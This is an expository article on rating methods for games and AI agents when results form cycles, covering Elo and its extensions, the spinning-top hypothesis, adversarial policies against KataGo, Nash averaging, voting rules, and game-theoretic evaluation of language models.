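Balduzzi and colleagues compare Elo with the simplest version of mElo, which has one pair of coordinates, on seven versions of AlphaGo and Zen. Unlike Elo, mElo predicts the correct favourite in all three matchups in the cycle. It gives the value version a 72% chance of beating the policy version, the policy version a 98% chance of beating Zen, and Zen a 55% chance of beating the value version.

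| Measure of error on eight programs | Elo | mElo |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix error | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Log loss | 1.41 | 1.27 |

The matrix error is the square root of the summed squared differences between actual and predicted win rates. Eight programs give 56 win rates, counting both sides of each match, so the typical error falls from about 11 percentage points to 5. Log loss penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong. It could not have fallen to zero, because even exact win probabilities have some log loss when results are random.

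Much of the improvement comes from the three matches that form the cycle. Based on the rounded win rates, they account for about 60% of Elo's total squared error across all 28 pairings. In the other 25, the typical error falls only from about 7 points to 5.

These figures describe a fit to known results, and Balduzzi and colleagues report no test on games or pairings left out of the fit. Elo uses eight numbers to describe the 28 pairings and mElo uses 24, so mElo was bound to fit more closely, even if some of what it fitted was noise. The comparison shows that mElo can represent this cycle, but not that it would have predicted the cycle or would forecast new matches better than Elo.

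### Strength and consistency

A poor Elo fit is also weak evidence of cycles. Hamilton and colleagues simulate three players who can play only rock or scissors, so playing rock more often is always better. In one case the players choose rock 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and a coin toss settles draws. The first beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70% of the time, and the first beats the third 90% of the time. Elo ratings that matched the first two results would predict 84% for the third. Elo therefore can't fit all three results exactly, even though the game has no cycle.

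Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, argue that many real games are like this. They drop the separate rating from mElo and keep only the term that gives each player two coordinates, which they call a disc game. They prove that, apart from borderline cases, a disc game is either fully transitive or has a cycle that runs through all the players. It is transitive if the players' points all lie on one side of some line through the centre, because their angles then give a ranking, and it has the cycle if the points surround the centre.

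In the transitive case, Bertrand and colleagues rewrite the formula with two numbers that are easier to interpret:

log-odds of A beating B = consistency of A × consistency of B × (strength of A − strength of B)

The stronger player is always the favourite. Consistency determines how reliably a player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones, and if every player has a consistency of 1, the disc formula is ordinary Elo. The formula exactly fits the table with log-odds of 2, 2 and 1 when A, B and C have strengths of 1, 0 and −1 and consistencies of 0.71, 2.83 and 0.71. It fits this table without a cycle, even though the Hodge decomposition assigns a third of the table to one.

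The same formula also works for the polarizing language model A, which a Bradley–Terry fit rated below B although a majority preferred A to both rivals. It reproduces all three results if A, B and C have strengths of 2, 1 and 0 and consistencies of 0.083, 2.43 and 1.21. These strengths rank A first, and A's very low consistency keeps its matches close to even.

A table with more than three players may need more than one disc. Bertrand and colleagues show that any table of finite log-odds is a sum of discs, of which at most one is transitive. They call a game transitive if its largest disc is transitive. Such a game can still have cycles, because the smaller discs can create them among players of similar strength. In their analysis, the largest disc for a table of Go programs is transitive, which is compatible with a cycle among three of the programs.

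### Tests on hidden results

Bertrand and colleagues did test their predictions on results that they had left out. They hid 20% of the win rates in each table, fitted several models to the rest, and measured the mean squared error on the hidden part. They started with artificial tables that ranged from pure Elo to a pure cycle:

| Model | Pure Elo | Equal mix | Pure cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | almost 0 | 0.036 | 0.079 |
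| mElo | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 0.0046 |
| One disc | almost 0 | 0.034 | almost 0 |
| Two discs | almost 0 | 0.0025 | almost 0 |

One disc can represent a ranking or a cycle, but not both, so it did hardly better than Elo on a table that mixed them. Using two discs cut the error by more than 90%.

The low accuracy of mElo on the pure Elo table is surprising, since mElo includes Elo as a special case. This is probably because Bertrand and colleagues tested a different version, which subtracts average win rates from the probabilities instead of using log-odds. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about the formula Balduzzi and colleagues proposed.

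On tables of games between computer players, the discs predicted hidden results better on average than Elo or this version of mElo. The gains were largest in games that researchers already considered cyclic, such as a simplified form of poker. On two tables of random numbers, models with more parameters did worse because they fitted the noise. Extra parameters also did not help in Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, and Bertrand and colleagues could not explain why.

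Bertrand and colleagues also analysed more than 4.7 million chess games between more than 40,000 strong human players on the website Lichess. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the largest disc was fully transitive. With fewer games per pair, the win rates were noisier and the pattern was less clear. People who have played the same opponent more than 80 times are a small and unusual group, so this result may not hold for chess players in general.

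Bertrand and colleagues also used more than 1.7 million tournament games between 20,000 players of the strategy game StarCraft II. Even among pairs with more than 200 games, the results looked less transitive than in chess. At first, adding a consistency score for each player made predictions of hidden results worse because the model fitted noise. After they added a penalty that kept these scores close to 1, the model could predict better than Elo, but the improvement was smaller than for the computer players.

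## Games whose strategies form cycles: chess, StarCraft and Go

The cycle of two AlphaGo versions and Zen involved three of eight programs, too few to show how common cycles are among all the ways of playing a game. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose a general answer in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*. They expect that in games such as tic-tac-toe, Go and the video game StarCraft II, very weak and very strong strategies form few cycles, while middling ones form many. A diagram that stacked all possible strategies by strength, with the best at the top, and used width to show the number of cycles at each level would look like a spinning top. If this is right, a single rating should work best for the strongest players, usually the ones people most want to rank.

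### Why middling strategies can form long cycles

The two narrow ends have a simple explanation in a game like Go or chess, which has no dice and no hidden information. Suppose every match consists of two games, one with each colour. Every member of a cycle has to beat one member and lose to another. A perfect player never loses such a match, and a player who is perfect at losing never wins one, so neither can be part of a cycle.

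For the middle of the skill range, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long cycles exist in any game whose players can exchange enough information through their moves while either side can still win. For example, a thousand Go strategies could use their opening moves as a code to identify themselves to each other. All of them contain the same table of which strategy should beat which, and after the opening, the designated loser plays badly on purpose. The table can specify any set of results, including a cycle through all thousand strategies. A code of n yes-or-no signals can distinguish 2^n strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues calculate that Go allows at least 1,000 signals, and therefore a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

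The theorem relies on programs that throw games by prior arrangement, so it reveals little about players who are trying to win. It does suggest why cycles might be rarer among strong players. Moves used to send a code are rarely the best moves, and strong opponents punish them, so strong players have fewer chances to use this method. But the theorem only gives a minimum length for the longest cycle, and strong players could form cycles in some other way, so data are needed to find out whether they do.

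### Sorting strategies into layers

Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies for nine games, mostly board games on small boards. Chess was not included. To get players of different strengths, they varied how many moves ahead a program looked or how many continuations it simulated before moving. For StarCraft II, they used agents from the training of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level.

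They measured the shape of each game with a method called Nash clustering. Suppose two people each pick one program from a table to play for them, and may pick at random. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium if neither person can gain by changing only their own choice. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is for both people to pick each option at random a third of the time. Nash clustering finds the equilibrium for the whole table and puts the programs picked in that equilibrium into the top layer. It then removes those programs and repeats the process on the rest to form each lower layer, until no programs are left.

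Take six programs with these results:

| Program | Beats | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| A | everyone | 1 |
| B | C, F | 2 |
| C | D, E, F | 2 |
| D | B, E, F | 2 |
| E | B, F | 3 |
| F | no one | 4 |

A is always the best choice, so it fills the top layer alone. Without A, the best choice is an even mixture of B, C and D, which beat each other in a cycle. E beats B but loses to this mixture on average, so it drops to the next layer. The layers contain one, three, one and one programs, which gives them the shape of a small spinning top.

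The size of a layer is only a rough measure of cycles. This table has a second cycle across two layers, since E beats B, B beats C, and C beats E. Identical copies of one program can also fill a layer without forming a cycle. The method does guarantee that each layer's mixture at least breaks even, on average, against every program in the layers below it.

In the sampled games, the layers of middling strength were the largest, as Czarnecki and colleagues had predicted. But this shape depends partly on the sample, because a sampler that produces few distinct programs at the extremes of strength will find small layers there. The sampler also could not produce a program designed to beat one particular opponent, because changing how far a program looks ahead or how much it simulates only makes the same general player stronger or weaker.

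### A test on human chess games

In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for the same shape in games between people. They collected more than a billion games from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. The tables they analysed use far fewer, because they sampled 120,000 Lichess games per month, or about 1.4 million for each year from 2013 to 2020.

Most pairs of players never play each other, so Sanjaya and colleagues grouped players into narrow rating bins and treated each bin as a single strategy. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The entry for two bins is the average score of one against the other, with games as white and as black weighted equally. If the sample had no games for one color, they used the score that Elo predicts.

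They measured non-transitivity, their term for departures from a transitive order, by the size of the layers that Nash clustering produced and by the number of three-way cycles through each bin. In counting cycles, they treated any average result above zero as a win, however small. (Finding the longest cycle would have been a more direct measure, but no known method can do it quickly for a large table.) Both measures were highest for ratings between about 1300 and 1700 and fell on either side. The pattern was similar in every year and on both websites. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in online games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

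Most of the players also have ratings between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles may be one reason so many people get stuck there, because a player at that level has to learn to beat many different styles.

The large number of players at middle ratings could also explain the cycles there. If two bins are 10 rating points apart, the stronger one should win 51.4% of decisive games. After 25 such games, the weaker bin would be ahead about 44% of the time. When results are this close to coin flips, almost a quarter of all triples form cycles, even if the true win probabilities contain none. Very high and very low ratings have few players, so more pairs of bins have no games. For those pairs, the table uses Elo's predictions, which can't form a cycle. The method could therefore find a bulge of cycles at middle ratings even if chess results fitted the Elo formula perfectly.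 One could check this by using the formula to simulate as many games for each pair of bins as the real data contain, then counting the cycles again. Sanjaya and colleagues do not report such a check.

Bins can also hide real cycles. Suppose players at every rating are equally divided among three styles, and each style beats one of the others and loses to the third. Individual players would often form cycles, but the average results between bins would show none because the styles cancel out. But if the mix of styles changes with rating, the averages for three bins can themselves form a cycle, as the majorities of three groups of voters can.

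The evidence for a bulge of cycles in human chess is weak. Bertrand and colleagues looked at pairs of individual Lichess players instead of grouping players into bins, and found a clearer ranking among pairs who had played each other more often. This is consistent with much of the apparent cycling in chess being noise, although their players were stronger than most of those in the 1300–1700 range.

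### KataGo, an amateur and a program trained to beat KataGo

Go has a much clearer cycle, which includes a program stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) studied KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. They trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

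KataGo plays better if it examines more positions before each move, so Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against several amounts of search:

| Positions KataGo examines per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, so they could easily be off by 10 percentage points, but even then the adversary would win more than half of its games.

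The adversary is nonetheless a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. Wang and colleagues then let the public play against it on a Go server for a month. After more than 2,300 games, its rank was about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

The test against people was limited because the adversary chose its moves by predicting that they would reply as KataGo does. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped it much, because it was also bad at beating versions of KataGo that it had not trained against. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

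The weakness is more general than those two figures show. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games, then played without computer help and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the public server. Other people have since used the same idea against several of the strongest programs.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers added hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy as starting points for a small share of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 test games against a new version of KataGo that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

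Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three kinds of defence. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on such positions for longer. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. Finally, they trained a new program with a transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type was to blame. Each time, they trained new adversaries against the result:

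| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made the attacks harder. The adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo examined 65,536 positions, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. Another new adversary beat the nine-round version 81% of the time at 512 positions per move, but only 4% of the time at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed opponent takes few resources, but none of their defences stopped an opponent that could keep learning.

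Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. A program that only faces opponents with its own style of play may never encounter the positions it misjudges. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but did not test this. In a simulation based on their chess tables, Sanjaya and colleagues found that a learning process reached the strongest strategies when it kept a population of at least 50 strategies, enough to cover most layers. But their simulated learner only chose among existing rating bins, so the result is little evidence about how to find unknown weaknesses in Go.

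### Do cycles thin out near the top?

Wang and colleagues take the loop as evidence against the idea that results become mostly transitive among highly skilled players. In the strictest version of the spinning top, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. KataGo and the adversary would have to share a layer with every player who loses to KataGo and beats the adversary, from casual players to professionals. This version could still hold, but any narrow layers at the top would have to be above KataGo's.

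Nash clustering is less strict and allows some upsets between layers, but the layers it produces depend on which programs are in the table. With only KataGo, an amateur and the adversary, all three would share a layer. If a program that beats all three were added, it would take the top layer alone, and the loop would move down to the second. The strategies that Czarnecki and colleagues sampled by varying search could therefore form a spinning top without providing any information about opponents like the adversary.

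Although KataGo beats every human, it may well still be far from perfect play and so belong to the wide part of the spinning top, which would make its losses consistent with the hypothesis. But nobody knows how far from perfect the best Go programs are, so we can't use the hypothesis to identify which of them are strong enough for their ratings to be safe from such upsets. Strong programs plausibly form few cycles among themselves, but the Go results show that this does not protect them from a weak program trained to beat them.

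### What a rating predicts

Fitting Elo ratings to the 1,000 games at 4,096 positions per move would put the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. On the public server, the same adversary ranked among beginners. Each rating correctly summarizes the games it is based on but does not predict the results of the other games.

Ratings work well as long as a player meets the usual kinds of opponents. They can fail badly if someone chooses the opponent, and adding that opponent to the rating pool hardly helps. Suppose a program beats each of 99 rivals 99% of the time. If one adversary that beats the program 97% of the time joins the pool, and all pairs meet equally often, the program's average win rate falls only from 99% to 98%.

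Game theorists measure a player's worst case by its exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could gain against it than perfect play on both sides would give. Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for a game as large as Go. A successful adversary's gain gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability, but if a search finds no such adversary, it may only have been too short.

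Players who are closely matched against each other can also differ in how exploitable they are. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison used only one training run per agent.

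## Nash averaging and the re-ranking of Atari agents

An average win rate counts every opponent equally, so it depends on who is in the pool. A single adversary barely lowers a strong Go program's average, but a hundred copies of that adversary would lower the average from 99% to about 51%, even though the copies add no information. Near-copies are common in practice, because developers release many versions of one program and test suites contain many similar tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore looked for a rating that stays the same when someone adds a copy.

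### How a copy changes the averages

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 99% of the time. A 99% chance of winning means log-odds of 4.6, so each player has log-odds of 4.6 against one opponent and −4.6 against the other, which average zero. Now a copy of C joins, with the same results as C against A and B and even odds against C.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the copy | Average before | Average after |
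|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4.6 | −4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | −1.15 |
| B | −4.6 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0 | 1.15 |
| C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 4.6 | −4.6 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

B now looks best because its win over C counts twice, and A looks worst because its loss to C counts twice. Elo ratings shift the same way. If the win rates are 90% instead of 99%, adding one copy of C puts B more than 120 Elo points above A.

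Adding copies of one player can also make the forecast for two others less accurate. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these three players gives A a 78% chance of beating C, already below the true 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, the figure drops to about 63%, because most of the games the model is fitted to are now close ones against B.

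The same thing happens with tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues give three agents scores on three tasks, then add a fourth task that is a minor variant of the third:

| Agent | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average of three | Variant of task 3 | Average of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89 | 93 | 76 | 86 | 77 | 84 |
| B | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 85 |
| C | 79 | 74 | 99 | 84 | 98 | 88 |

The extra task reverses the whole ranking, and someone who assembles a test suite could easily do this by accident.

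### Rating against an equilibrium mixture

Nash averaging replaces the plain average with a weighted one. The weights come from the same kind of game as in Nash clustering, in which two imaginary players each pick a competitor or a random mixture. The payoff here is the log-odds of a player's own pick beating the other's, and the equilibrium is a mixture that no competitor can beat on average. Each competitor's rating is its expected log-odds against that mixture:

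rating of A = sum over all competitors j of (weight of j) × (log-odds of A beating j)

There can be several such mixtures. With two copies of C, for example, the players can divide C's weight between the copies in any proportion. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the mixture with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, and prove that there is exactly one. Two different mixtures cannot tie for the highest entropy, because a blend of them would also be an equilibrium and would have higher entropy than either.

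In the example with the copy, the weights are 1/3 for A, 1/3 for B, and 1/6 for each version of C. A's rating is 4.6/3 − 4.6/6 − 4.6/6 = 0, B's rating is −4.6/3 + 4.6/6 + 4.6/6 = 0, and each version of C has a rating of 4.6/3 − 4.6/3 = 0. These are the same ratings as before the copy was added.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a copy of a competitor always takes a share of the original's weight and changes nobody's rating, a property called clone invariance. They also work out the two simplest kinds of data. If the results are purely cyclic, so that every plain average is zero, all competitors get equal weight and a rating of zero. If the results are additive, all the weight goes to the competitor with the highest score, or is split equally among those tied for it. Each competitor's rating is then their own score minus the top score, so the Bradley–Terry ranking stays the same.

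Between these extremes, Nash averaging can erase much of the ranking. For example, 55% of users prefer the polarizing language model A to B, and 55% prefer it to C, but a Bradley–Terry fit rated A below B. Nash averaging puts all the weight on A and rates it first, in line with the majority preferences. But only results against A then count, so B and C are both rated −0.20, even though 95% of users prefer B to C.

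Nash averaging does respond to a single adversary that beats a strong Go program. Suppose the program nearly always beats its 99 other rivals, which are evenly matched with each other and beat the adversary 99% of the time. Nash averaging treats the 99 rivals as copies of one player, finds a three-way cycle, and gives all 101 competitors the same rating. The program's rating now fully reflects its weakness against the adversary but no longer reflects its 99 lopsided wins.

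### Twenty Atari agents and an adversary who picks the games

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of old Atari video games on which researchers test learning programs. By 2018 several programs had average scores well above a human's. Balduzzi and colleagues took published scores on 54 of the games for 20 agents, including a human baseline and a program that pressed buttons at random. They rescaled the scores in each game to run from 0 to 1 because the games use very different scoring systems.

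The imaginary contest here is between a player who picks an agent and wants a high score, and an adversary who picks a game and wants a low one. An agent's rating is its average score over the adversary's mixture of games. In the example with three tasks, the adversary picks task 1 about 70% of the time and task 3 about 30%. A and C then both average 85.06, and B averages 85.00. Adding the variant of task 3 changes none of these figures, because the adversary gains nothing by picking it.

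Under Nash averaging, five Atari agents, including the human, tied for first place with a rating of 0.354. On the plain average, the human scored 0.47 and the best program 0.76. The adversary put all its weight on five of the 54 games, including Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, two games on which the average agent's rescaled score was below 0.1. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest that programs seemed better than people because the collection had many games that suited the programs of the time and few that tested specifically human skills.

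All agents in the equilibrium mixture have the same rating by construction, because the first player would drop any agent that scored lower than the others. The tie therefore doesn't show that the human and the best programs were equally good overall. The human's place in the mixture means that they did well on some games where the programs did badly. Balduzzi and colleagues also used a standard solver that finds an equilibrium but not necessarily the one with the highest entropy.

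The result also covers programs from 2018 and earlier. In 2020 DeepMind presented Agent57, which beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the suite. A program that outscores the human on every game would remove the human from the tie.

### A tie that breaks suddenly

Balduzzi and colleagues also mix a cycle with a ranking to see how the ratings change. In the cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with log-odds of 1. They then add t times a ranking that puts A one point above B and B one point above C. The log-odds become 1 + t for A against B, 1 + t for B against C, and 1 − 2t for C against A.

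As t grows, A's plain average rises steadily and C's falls. But Nash averaging rates all three at zero as long as C beats A, which it does until t reaches 0.5. Above 0.5, A beats both rivals and gets all the weight.

| | t = 0.49 | t = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance against B | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| B's chance against C | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| A's chance against C | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Weights of A, B and C | 49.7%, 0.7%, 49.7% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
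| Ratings of A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1.51, −0.02 |

A change of one percentage point in A's results against C lowers B's rating by 1.51, or 262 Elo points, although B doesn't play in that match. About 40,000 games between A and C would be needed to reliably distinguish a 50.5% chance from an even match, so with real data, luck could easily decide which column we see.

Nash averaging has a continuity theorem, which Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge is weak. If every measured log-odds value is within 0.1 of the true value, no competitor has true expected log-odds above 0.1 against the mixture calculated from the measurements. The mixture therefore remains hard to beat, but small measurement errors can still make the weights and ratings jump.

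*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) avoids the jump by subtracting a penalty from each player's payoff. One common penalty grows with the sum of the squared weights, so it favours even mixtures. The paper shows that the equilibrium is then unique and that small changes in the data change it only slightly. A user can also regain some control over the result by adding the cost of running each agent to the penalty.

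Smoothing the equilibrium with a penalty on the weights breaks clone invariance. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, with a win counting 1 and a loss −1, and the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights. A, B and C each get a third. If a copy of C is added, A's weight falls to 27%, B's rises to 36%, and the two versions of C share another 36%, because splitting C's weight between two copies reduces the penalty. Balduzzi and colleagues had already noted that an earlier way of smoothing the equilibrium was not invariant either.

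### Giving each game a vote

Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks, discards most of the tasks, and gives results that depend heavily on which agents take part. They propose treating each task as a voter who ranks the agents by score. This method compares scores only within each game, so they don't need rescaling. Nash averaging on raw Atari scores, by contrast, would put all its weight on Skiing, where every agent scores below −10,000.

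They compared the approaches on eight programs and 54 Atari games. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to an earlier program called DQN, outscored each of the others on a majority of games. An option that wins every head-to-head comparison in this way is called a Condorcet winner. All nine voting rules they tried put Rainbow first, but Nash averaging gave a four-way tie. They then added a human and a random player:

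| Agents | Tied for first under Nash averaging | Games that received weight |
|---|---|---|
| Eight programs | Rainbow, Distributional DQN, A3C, Dueling DDQN | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% |
| The same eight, a human and a random player | Rainbow, Distributional DQN, A3C, the human | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% |

Breakout is the only game with weight in both rows. Dueling DDQN drops out of the tie even though its raw scores are unchanged. Part of the change may come from the rescaling, since a new highest or lowest score in a game changes every agent's rescaled score.

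AgentBench, a 2023 test of language models, has eight tasks, such as using a database and shopping online. GPT-4 came first on seven of them. The adversary put 86.5% of its weight on web shopping, the only task where GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 tied with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. All the voting rules put GPT-4 first. The adversary's ranking might be more useful for finding out whether a model has a weakness, but it's a poor guide to which model will usually do better.

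Different voting rules can also produce different rankings. With the human added to the Atari data, Rainbow still beat each rival on most games in head-to-head comparisons, but the human had the top score on 19 games and Rainbow on only 11. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, put the human first. So did the single transferable vote, which eliminates weak candidates and passes their votes on. Borda put the human sixth, and five other rules put the human seventh out of ten. Whether the programs had overtaken people therefore depends on the voting rule.

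The two approaches also differ in who decides how much each task matters. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that Nash averaging takes this control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with the weights. Nash averaging also ignores any difference between games that doesn't affect the agents being compared. With voting, a user who cares about one game can count its vote twice, but these voting rules also count a task twice if it was duplicated by accident. Lanctot and colleagues accept this because they think users should be able to set the weights.

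### Maximal lotteries

The rule that Lanctot and colleagues recommend is closely related to Nash averaging. For each pair of agents, it calculates a margin, which is the number of votes for the first over the second minus the number for the second over the first. Two imaginary players then play the same game as before, but with margins as payoffs instead of log-odds. The equilibrium mixture is a maximal lottery, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) describes it in the same terms.

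The margin depends on how many tasks an agent won, not on the size of each win. An agent that scores ten times as high as another on one game but slightly lower on seven others loses by seven votes to one. A second difference from Nash averaging is that this method ranks agents by their weights in the mixture, not by their expected result against it.

A Condorcet winner receives all the weight. Lanctot and colleagues rank the others by removing the winners and repeating the calculation, much as Nash clustering sorts strategies into layers. This puts the polarizing language model and its rivals in the order A, B, C, separating the two models that Nash averaging left tied.

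Maximal lotteries always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, and if two separate groups of voters would choose the same winner, the combined group does too. No rule without randomness can satisfy both conditions. Maximal lotteries also protect against looser copies than Nash averaging does. In voting theory, two options are clones if no voter ranks a third option between them, even if every voter prefers one clone to the other. The tests in *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) use such clones, placing each one directly above or below the original in every task's ranking.

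The weights can still depend on very few votes. Lanctot and colleagues applied their method to 33,000 conversations that Arena released in 2023 and found a cycle among three of the weaker models. RWKV-4-Raven-14B beat ChatGLM-6B by 20 votes, ChatGLM-6B beat GPT4All-13B-snoozy by two, and GPT4All beat RWKV by two. GPT4All received 83% of the weight in the lottery, and the others received 8% each. In a three-way cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so GPT4All's large share comes from RWKV's 20-vote win over ChatGLM. Because two of the margins are only two votes, the cycle could easily be due to chance. Raw margins also grow with the number of times a pair meets, so on a site like Arena they depend partly on how the site chooses its pairs.

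### Counting contradicted votes

In *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024) return to giving each agent one number, but fit it differently. In their first example, two voters rank the agents A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of A and B by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But A wins 70% of its comparisons and C only 60%, so Elo puts A first. B is directly below A in every vote, which makes it a clone of A in the looser sense, and A's lead comes entirely from beating B in all five votes.

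The Kemeny–Young voting rule instead picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences. The order C, A, B contradicts four of the 15 preferences in these votes, because two voters prefer both A and B to C. The order A, C, B contradicts five. Checking every order soon becomes impractical, because 16 agents can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways.

Soft Condorcet Optimization, or SCO, gives every agent a rating θ and replaces the count with a smooth approximation:

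cost of a vote for A over B = 1 / (1 + e^((θ(A) − θ(B)) / τ))

The constant τ sets how sharply the loss changes with the gap between two ratings. A vote for A over B adds almost no loss if A's rating is far above B's, and almost 1 if it is far below. A Bradley–Terry fit also penalizes a vote for the lower-rated option, but its loss keeps growing as B's lead grows, so a few surprising results can shift the ratings a lot. Because the SCO loss for a vote never exceeds 1, the larger group of voters prevails in each disagreement. Lanctot and colleagues prove that if there is a Condorcet winner, the best possible fit gives it the highest rating allowed. However, the ratings only give an order and no longer predict the chance of winning.

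An optimizer can't always find the best fit, because the total loss can have several local minima. On real elections and other rankings with up to 500 options, SCO ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the number of options. With more than 500 options, it did so in only 56% of cases. SCO also gives up clone consistency, the property that motivated Nash averaging. Kemeny–Young doesn't satisfy it, so a method that reproduces Kemeny–Young's rankings can't either.

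SCO's main advantage is with sparse data. Lanctot and colleagues simulated tournaments among 20 players of known skill, and SCO came closest to the true order when at least 59% of pairs had never met. Maximal lotteries were among the least accurate methods in these tournaments. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) applies SCO to a more complete set of results, treating each of up to 360 games as a voter.

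The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, between 52,958 people, which was far too many for maximal lotteries. Each game orders 21 pairs of players, so a random ranking would get 10.5 pairs wrong on average. On games left out of the fit, Elo got 8.34 wrong and SCO 8.10. This small gain is probably slightly overstated, because 8.10 was the lowest error on the test games during fitting and the error rose again afterwards. A variant of SCO with a different loss function did slightly better, at 8.05. That variant favours high win rates, as Elo does, and ranks A first in the five-vote example, so the better forecasts probably don't come from putting Condorcet winners first.

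## Game-theoretic ratings for language models

An Arena vote depends on the prompt as well as on the two models that answer it. Nash averaging has only two players, with exactly opposed interests, so it can't represent the choice of a prompt and both models. If both players pick models, the results first have to be averaged over all prompts, and a question that a thousand users ask counts a thousand times. If one player picks a model and the other a prompt, as in the Atari comparison, the prompt player looks for prompts on which models do badly, including prompts that defeat every model and so don't help anyone choose between them.

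Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, propose a game with three players instead. The team, at Google DeepMind, calls it king of the hill:

| Player | Picks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| King | a model | from +1 if a judge prefers its answer to −1 if the judge prefers the rebel's, with half points and zero in between |
| Rebel | a model | the opposite of the king's payoff, but always −1 if it picks the same model as the king |
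| Prompt player | a prompt | the size of the king's win or loss, from 0 to 1 |

The prompt player's payoff is highest for prompts that separate the two models, whichever wins, and zero for prompts that all models fail or answer equally well.

Without the special rule for the rebel, the king and the rebel could both pick the strongest model and tie on every prompt. The prompt player would then earn nothing whatever it picked, so its choice of prompts would be arbitrary and the outcome uninformative.

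Liu and colleagues rate each model by what the king would gain from switching to it while the other two players keep to their equilibrium mixtures:

rating of A = king's expected payoff from always picking A − king's expected payoff at equilibrium

No rating can be above zero, because the king would otherwise switch. A negative rating is the cost of insisting on that model.

### Too many equilibria

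When two players have exactly opposed interests, all equilibria give a player the same expected payoff, and a computer can find one quickly. Neither is true of games in general. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to choose one over the other.

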